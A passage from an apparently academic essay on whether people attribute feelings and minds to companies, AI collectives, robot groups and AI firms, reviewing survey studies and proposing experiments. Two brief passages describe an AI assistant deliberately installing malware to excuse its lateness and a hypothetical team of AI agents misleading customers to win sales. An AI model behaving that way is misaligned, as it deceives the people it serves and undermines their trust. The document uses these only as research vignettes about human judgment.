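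3. Do the same with A and B exchanged, and add the two results.
4. Find the division with the lowest total relative to the size of the smaller set. Its total is Φ.

With only two switches there is just one way to divide them:

| | Uncertainty about switch 1 | Uncertainty about switch 2 | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch reverses its own setting | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Each switch copies the other's setting | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

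The two switches in the first row are separate and just happen to be side by side. List thinks a company resembles the first row more than a brain does, for three reasons. Companies consist of fairly self-contained units. If half of a board began to act randomly, the other directors could still carry on in an orderly way. And most of the thinking happens within individuals, not between them. He expects Φ to be far lower for a group than for a mouse's brain.

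The theory also says that when one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious, which would rule out experience in any company whose employees each have a higher Φ than the company. Schwitzgebel objects that a complicated enough election could then make all the voters unconscious, even though they would still behave normally. List's three reasons don't depend on this part of the theory. The theory also doesn't have to be completely right for his argument to work, as long as a high Φ is necessary for a high level of consciousness.

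That condition is controversial, and List presents his argument as tentative. He estimates that Φ is low without calculating it, which would require an exact diagram of how the parts of a company affect one another. He also discusses a theory that links consciousness to a "global workspace", a central exchange that spreads information through a system. Under this theory, groups could in principle be conscious. List rejects some rival theories partly because they imply that thermostats are conscious, but integrated information theory also implies that very simple systems have a tiny amount of consciousness.

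List does rely on some intuitions, since he wants a theory to count people and dogs as conscious and tables as not. But almost everyone agrees about these cases, and none of them is a group. His conclusion about companies therefore doesn't assume what it is supposed to show, as an appeal to the oddness of group feelings would.

### How far the intuition should move someone who is undecided

People's denials are evidence that companies feel nothing only to the extent that people would be less likely to deny it if companies did feel. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that companies feel and that they don't, and then learns that most people deny it. With invented figures, the effect would be:

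| Chance that most people deny it if companies feel nothing | Chance that most people deny it if companies do feel | New probability that companies feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

It is hard to see how people could be good at noticing a company's feelings, as the first row requires. Acme has no face on which to show a feeling of its own, and people would naturally attribute any sign of one in a press release to the staff. Survey answers therefore belong close to the last row. A philosopher's considered judgment may deserve the second row, because she might have noticed a reason that she can't yet put into words. In either case, an undecided person should change their view very little.

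The same calculation shows why debunking the intuition is not evidence that companies are conscious. If people would be equally likely to deny that companies feel whether or not companies do, their denials leave the probability unchanged. Similarly, learning that a thermometer reading ten degrees is broken is not evidence that the day is hot. Someone who doubts that companies feel because companies have no nervous system, or because so little information passes between their members, has as much reason to doubt it as before.

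## How people may judge AI collectives and AI companies

Companies are no longer the only organised groups that people describe as if they had minds. AI developers run many copies of one chatbot at the same time, and they combine AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, into teams. When people talk about what "the AI" wants or feels, they may have one program in mind, or any of these:

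- a company that makes AI, which is a group of people like any other firm
- many copies of one model, which run the same software and often share a name and a voice
- a team of different agents, such as one that plans a trip, one that books it and one that checks the bill

Copies of an AI, or a team of AIs, form an AI collective if they act together and people can speak of them as one. Most available ratings are of single chatbots and robots. A rating of one chatbot doesn't measure how people judge a thousand of them as a group, just as a rating of one cashier doesn't measure how people judge the supermarket.

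### Ratings of single systems

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 US adults rate fourteen AIs and twelve other things, including a corporation. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of half the items, and rated each from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("a great deal") on several questions. The agency questions were about making plans and self-control, and the experience questions were about pain and pleasure. For moral agency, participants judged how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and whether it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. For moral patiency, they judged how wrong it would be to harm the thing and whether it deserved moral concern.

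| | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human | Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 21.9 | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy: 39.4 | 93.7 | High |
| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner: 4.9 | Jennie: 16.9 | 96.9 | Low |
| Moral agency | Roomba: 23.2 | Tesla's Full Self-Driving car: 54.6 | 94.3 | Very high |
| Moral patiency | Roomba: 18.4 | Jennie: 35.9 | 95.4 | Moderate |

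The labels for the corporation come from Ladak and colleagues' summary. The corporation scored above all fourteen AIs on all four measures, which is surprising for experience. The description of Jennie, a robot puppy, included her responding to touch with facial expressions and sounds, while the corporation's covered only assets, liabilities and stock. People who judged feelings by behaviour alone should have rated the puppy higher. The difference was small, but a summative reading explains it well, because a corporation, unlike a robot puppy, has members who can feel.

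Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may come to see AIs more like corporations as the technology advances. People already attribute more agency than experience to both, and more moral agency than moral patiency. But the two differ in how moral agency relates to the other ratings. Among the AIs, each extra point of experience went with 0.26 extra points of moral agency, almost as many as each extra point of agency (0.28). Among the other entities rated, experience had no such association with moral agency once the researchers took agency into account. People may therefore hold an AI responsible partly because it seems to feel, whereas they blame companies that they think feel nothing. These are correlations, so a third factor, such as how lifelike an AI looks, could explain its ratings for both experience and moral agency.

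In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below adults. Participants in the survey by Ladak and colleagues rated ChatGPT's agency below an ant's. The different questions probably explain this, since someone can be impressed by ChatGPT's answers and still doubt that it needs self-control or has goals. The two studies agree on feelings. Stone's participants rated ChatGPT below everything except robots for experience, and Ladak and colleagues found no significant difference between ChatGPT and a rock.

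### Changing the description

Describing an AI system differently easily changes people's low ratings of its capacity for experience. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults about an invented assistant called Corion. In the first, participants read that Corion either could or couldn't turn itself on, choose its own goals and act independently. In the second, they read that it either did or didn't have senses, moods and emotions. The last two experiments combined the descriptions, so some participants read about an autonomous but non-sentient Corion, and others about the reverse.

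In the first experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised ratings of its sentience by about 30 points out of 100, although the description didn't mention feelings. But the autonomous Corion "turned themselves on when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room", and participants were asked to rate, among other things, whether Corion could perceive with its senses. Many of them must have concluded that something which reacts to a breeze can sense it, so the result is weaker evidence against the idea that people separate thinking from feeling than it seems. When the later experiments stated outright whether Corion was sentient, autonomy hardly affected ratings of sentience (partial η² of 0.02 in both, against 0.74 and 0.62 for the statement itself).

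Both descriptions increased people's moral concern for AIs in general, but only autonomy consistently made AIs seem more harmful. Neither had a consistent effect on support for banning advanced AI. If these results extend to collectives, a report that a group of agents made its own decisions could frighten readers without making them care much about the agents.

A real conversation may do less than a description. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shopping venues and a museum, and had them chat for fifteen minutes with Jackie, a companion made with the Replika app. Half had read that Jackie has a "deep mind and emotion", and half that Jackie has neither. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated AI in general before the chat and Jackie afterwards:

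| | AI in general, before | Jackie, after |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.24 | 3.92 |
| Experience | 2.31 | 2.29 |

After fifteen minutes with a program designed for emotional conversation, people were about as sceptical that it had feelings as they had been that AI in general did. The descriptions made no significant difference to how ratings changed, but with so few participants, the study could have detected only a large effect.

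People's earlier beliefs mattered more. Those who already thought that AI could feel tended to see Jackie as something they could bond with, and those who thought it could plan and reason tended to expect Jackie to inspire or improve them. Only two of the 46 participants regularly used an AI companion, so the study is about first meetings. People who have talked to the same companion for a year may see it very differently.

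### An AI that everyone agrees can feel

Someone who rates ChatGPT like a rock may still expect a later system to feel. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They collected the answers in May 2024, so opinions may have changed since. The median estimates of the probability that an AI with subjective experience exists were:

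| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Opinions varied widely. US adults' average estimate for 2024 was 16%, more than three times the median, so a minority must have given high figures.

The survey defined a being with subjective experience as one that perceives and feels things "from a single point of view". That definition is sensible for one system, but the answers don't show how respondents would judge collectives. A respondent who expects a chatbot to feel things by 2034 might think that a thousand copies of it would have a thousand points of view, or only one, or that the question makes no sense.

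Dreksler and colleagues also asked how society should treat an AI if people were confident that it had subjective experience. Strong majorities thought such an AI should be accountable for its actions, but support for giving it civil and political rights was much lower. Support for protecting it was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

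Companies' inability to feel may not be the only reason they get so little sympathy, because respondents didn't show much more concern for an AI that could feel than for a business. They may have doubted that an AI could feel and answered with today's chatbots in mind. Or they may have worried about what such an AI would do, since 59% of the US adults thought that AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without.

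### Robots in groups

Research on groups of robots comes closer to AI collectives, although robots have bodies and chatbots don't. *Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes* (Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues, 2017) compared people's reactions to single robots, varied groups and highly entitative groups in the United States and Japan. People viewed entitative groups more negatively than single robots and found them more threatening than varied groups. Compared with single robots, people attributed more mind to varied groups and were more willing to interact with them. The results were similar in both countries, despite cultural differences in how people see human groups.

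The trade-off that Waytz and Young found implies that each member of a more unified group will seem to have less mind, though it might also have led us to expect the most mind in the most unified group as a whole. If people who saw Fraune and colleagues' robots were thinking of them one by one, a varied group would therefore seem to contain more mind than a uniform one. Fraune and colleagues' finding is also about mind in general, which could mean planning, feeling or both.

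The way robots move can also make them look like a unit. *The Socially Invisible Robot* (2018) showed people pairs of simulated videos of robot groups moving in different ways, and the movement changed how entitative, or unit-like, the groups seemed. But the participants judged whether the robots were friendly, creepy, unnerving or comfortable to be near. These are viewers' reactions, and they don't show whether people thought a group had feelings, because a group can seem creepy either way.

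Bejarano, Reig and colleagues (2022), in *You Had Me at Hello*, studied how many minds people think they are dealing with when they meet a group of robots. The question matters even more for copies of a chatbot. Their 166 participants watched short animations in which three robots at a help desk introduced themselves. In some, the robots spoke in turn with different names and voices. In others, they all spoke at once with the same name and voice, or one spoke while the others stayed silent. The 42 introductions also varied in whether the robots said "I am", "we are" or "this is my", as if a body were a possession.

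The researchers sorted 1,112 responses in which participants described, in their own words, whom they could interact with. In 586, participants seemed to think that one mind controlled all the robots' bodies. "Riley is the mind behind the three, interconnected units," one wrote. In 542, they seemed to think that each robot had its own mind. Some responses fit both categories, often because one robot spoke for the group and the silent ones appeared to share a mind.

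The even split partly reflects which introductions the researchers chose. When two coders labelled the same responses, they agreed 84.7% of the time about "one mind" and 93.3% of the time about "a mind each". Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.46 and 0.14, where 1 is perfect, but Bejarano and colleagues point out that the correction is severe for labels on which coders would often agree by chance. Still, people evidently don't have a fixed rule that one body means one mind. They have to decide both how many individual minds an AI collective contains and whether the group has a mind of its own, whereas for a human group only the second is in question.

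These results show that unified robots can seem threatening and that several robots can seem to share a mind. They don't measure how much feeling people attribute to an AI collective itself. Someone could accept both findings and still think that the robots feel nothing, individually or as a group.

### When one chatbot does wrong

Judgments about one AI can also spread to others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) described an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, to about 720 people. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to create an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated the assistant, and either chatbot or human assistants in general, on scales from 1 to 7.

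| | After a neutral act | After the wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants would act immorally | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants would act immorally | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| Chatbot assistants deserve moral concern | 3.82 | 3.45 |
| Human assistants deserve moral concern | 5.89 | 5.53 |

One assistant's wrongdoing made people think worse of the rest, and the effect didn't differ significantly between chatbots and humans. In a second study, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants judged "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". This time the wrongdoing made people think worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but not of humans in general when Ezal was human. Yet participants expected less immoral behaviour from Ezal the AI than from Ezal the human.

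Manoli and colleagues suspect that AIs seem more alike because people see them as outsiders. People also know far more humans than AIs, so one bad human assistant does little to change their view of humans in general. Generalising from one copy of a chatbot to another is even reasonable, because the copies run the same software. If one copy gives a passenger the wrong refund deadline, the next may well do the same, whereas a second human clerk may know the right one.

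Participants mostly judged how likely other assistants were to do wrong, which is an expectation, so "blame" would be too strong a word for this effect. "Chatbot assistants in general" is also a category, like brunettes in the studies of human groups, and its members don't act as a group. Someone can distrust every chatbot on the market without thinking that the chatbots are coordinating.

### A thousand copies of Juno

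Suppose an airline has a chatbot called Juno. A thousand copies run at once, all with the same name and voice, and each talks to one passenger. They share a log, so what happens in one conversation can affect the others. Does Juno feel distressed when passengers insult it?

Participants would have to know whether "Juno" means the copy that a passenger is talking to or all thousand copies together. The explanations of why people deny feelings to companies then lead to different predictions, but no direct evidence yet supports any of them.

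If people attribute distress only to things with something like a human body, they should deny it equally to one copy of an AI and to a thousand copies, even if the thousand share a voice.

Knobe and Prinz suggest that people rule out feelings in anything made of other agents. If so, people could accept that one copy of Juno feels, but not that the thousand copies together do. This holds only if they see the copies as separate agents. People who see one mind in many conversations, as many of Bejarano and colleagues' participants did with three robots, would not have this reason to deny that Juno feels. The shared name and voice should therefore make people more willing to say that Juno as a whole feels.

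If people judge distress by behaviour, a chatbot can seem distressed more easily than a company, because it can complain, plead or ask a passenger to stop. A single copy could therefore seem distressed, but the thousand copies as a group would seem so only if they acted together, such as by closing the service for an hour.

According to the Agency Model, eyes, movement or interaction quickly incline people to attribute feelings. The model similarly predicts that people will be inclined to attribute feelings to a single copy of an AI, because the copy answers whoever talks to it. Nobody talks to a thousand copies at once, but a passenger who has dealt with Juno on the phone, on the website and at the gate may feel that she was dealing with the same individual each time.

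If people's judgments depend on their purposes, the number of copies matters less than the decision they face. A passenger who wants a refund would think about what Juno will do, while an engineer deciding whether to delete all the copies would be more likely to wonder whether the copies would mind.

The summative reading predicts that people will call the thousand copies distressed only if they think most of them are. People who doubt that one copy has feelings should therefore doubt that the group does. Employees seldom all feel the same thing at once, but copies of one program that receive the same insult will probably respond in much the same way. Someone who thinks a copy can feel should find it easy to say that they all feel the insult, so the rating for the thousand copies should be much closer to the rating for one copy than a company's rating is to an employee's.

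Given the trade-off between a group's mind and its members' minds, a thousand Junos with the same name and voice should seem more capable of planning as a group than a thousand copies with different names and voices, and each Juno should seem less capable of planning. The drop for each copy could be large, since it was much larger for fish than for students, and copies of a chatbot are at least as hard to tell apart as fish. But if feelings follow the pattern that Tanibe and colleagues found for cohesive groups, the thousand Junos should seem to feel a little more as a group and no less individually.

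### Separating the predictions

An experiment on Juno could not distinguish between the explanations if every participant answered that chatbots feel nothing. Researchers could avoid this by borrowing from the study of Corion, where a description of senses, moods and emotions raised ratings of sentience from about 6 to 69 out of 100. If participants first read that each copy of Juno has feelings, researchers could usefully ask them whether the thousand copies also have feelings as a group.

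The next step is to separate what the copies do from what the whole does, with two stories:

1. Passengers insult Juno during a storm. Each copy tells its own passenger that it is upset. The service as a whole carries on as usual.
2. Passengers insult Juno during a storm. No copy is upset by its own conversation or mentions the insults to its passenger, but each adds a line to the shared log. When the log reaches a certain length, the service closes for an hour and posts a notice, signed "Juno", that the abuse is distressing.

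Some participants would rate whether one copy is distressed, and others whether the thousand together are. For the thousand together, the predictions are:

| What people go by | Each copy complains separately | Only the service as a whole complains |
|---|---|---|
| A body like a human one | No | No |
| Not consisting of other agents | No, if they see a thousand agents | No, if they see a thousand agents |
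| Behaviour that goes with distress | No | Yes |
| Whether most of the copies are distressed | Yes | No |

The first two rows match, but ratings of one copy would distinguish them. People who require a body should resist saying that a copy is distressed, whatever happens in the story, while people who only rule out things made of agents should have no objection. Participants would also have to report how many minds they think Juno has. If they picture a single Juno in a thousand conversations, the first story is about one individual who complains a thousand times, and a "yes" no longer supports the summative reading.

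To test the trade-off, the researchers would give half of the participants the same stories, but with a different name and voice for each copy, and ask about planning as well as distress. A version about a thousand people in a call centre would also be useful. If participants said that the thousand Junos were distressed in the second story but the call centre wasn't, something about AI would be overriding the usual reluctance to attribute feelings to groups.

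### Teams of different agents

A team of AI agents in which one plans a trip, another books it and a third checks the bill is like a company with departments. No agent has to know the whole itinerary, just as no engineer in the story by Jenkins and colleagues knew how to build the space shuttle. People would probably say that the team knows the itinerary, and they might say so more readily of the team than of any agent in it.

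People should find it harder to attribute feelings to such a team than to a thousand Junos if they read the sentences summatively. The agents have different jobs and receive different information, so the one that books a bargain might seem pleased while the one that checks the bill seems worried. The trade-off predicts that people will attribute more of a mind to each agent than to each copy of Juno, and the results for varied robot groups in the study by Fraune and colleagues are weak evidence for that.

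People may also speak of a team metonymically, meaning only one of its members. Many teams have one agent that instructs the others and reports to the user. In 76 of the responses collected by Bejarano and colleagues, participants thought one robot was in charge of the others, and in 16 they thought one was a spokesperson. A user who complains that "the team didn't understand what I wanted" may mean only the agent she talked to, just as a remark about a company may be about its chief executive.

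### Companies that make AI

An AI company is an ordinary group agent, and the ratings of chatbots give no reason to think that people see it differently from Acme. People will probably accept that it plans to release a model and resist the idea that it is in pain. But an AI company sells a product that talks, often in the first person, and people can confuse the company with the product. A user who says that a company "apologised" may mean that its chatbot did.

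A chatbot's apology probably wouldn't make its company seem much warmer. In Tang and Gray's experiments, an apology from the chief executive made a restaurant seem warmer, but a server's apology didn't help, and a chatbot has less authority than a server. A chatbot's apology might help more if people came to see the chatbot as the embodiment of the company, as they see a well-known founder.

A talking product may also draw blame away from the people who made it. Ladak and colleagues worry about this because participants gave Tesla's car about as much moral agency as a chimpanzee. But the corporation scored well above the car. Manoli and colleagues describe a study by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about a human, an AI or a corporation whose decision put others at risk. When harm resulted, participants blamed the AI less than the human or the corporation. People have also blamed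 service robots less than the firms that use them. However, in several studies people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents, though those studies didn't compare the car with its manufacturer.

Reports of an incident can influence these judgments through the grammatical subject they use. Suppose an AI company's agents work together and mislead customers to win sales. A journalist could write that "one agent lied to close a deal", that "the agents wanted sales at any cost" or that "the company wanted sales at any cost". The first attributes a motive to one program, and the last to a firm or its managers. The second is the least clear, because it may mean that each agent had the motive, that most did, or that the agents had it jointly, and the pronoun "they" would fit all three readings.

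Cooley and colleagues changed people's sympathy for an accounting firm by rewording the description of the victim, and researchers could do the same with the description of the wrongdoers here. Participants would all read the same facts with one of the three sentences, then say how much they blame one agent, the agents as a group and the company, and whether each could feel sorry. If the sentence about "the agents" lowered blame for the company, companies would have a reason to prefer that wording, and readers a reason to ask who set the sales target.
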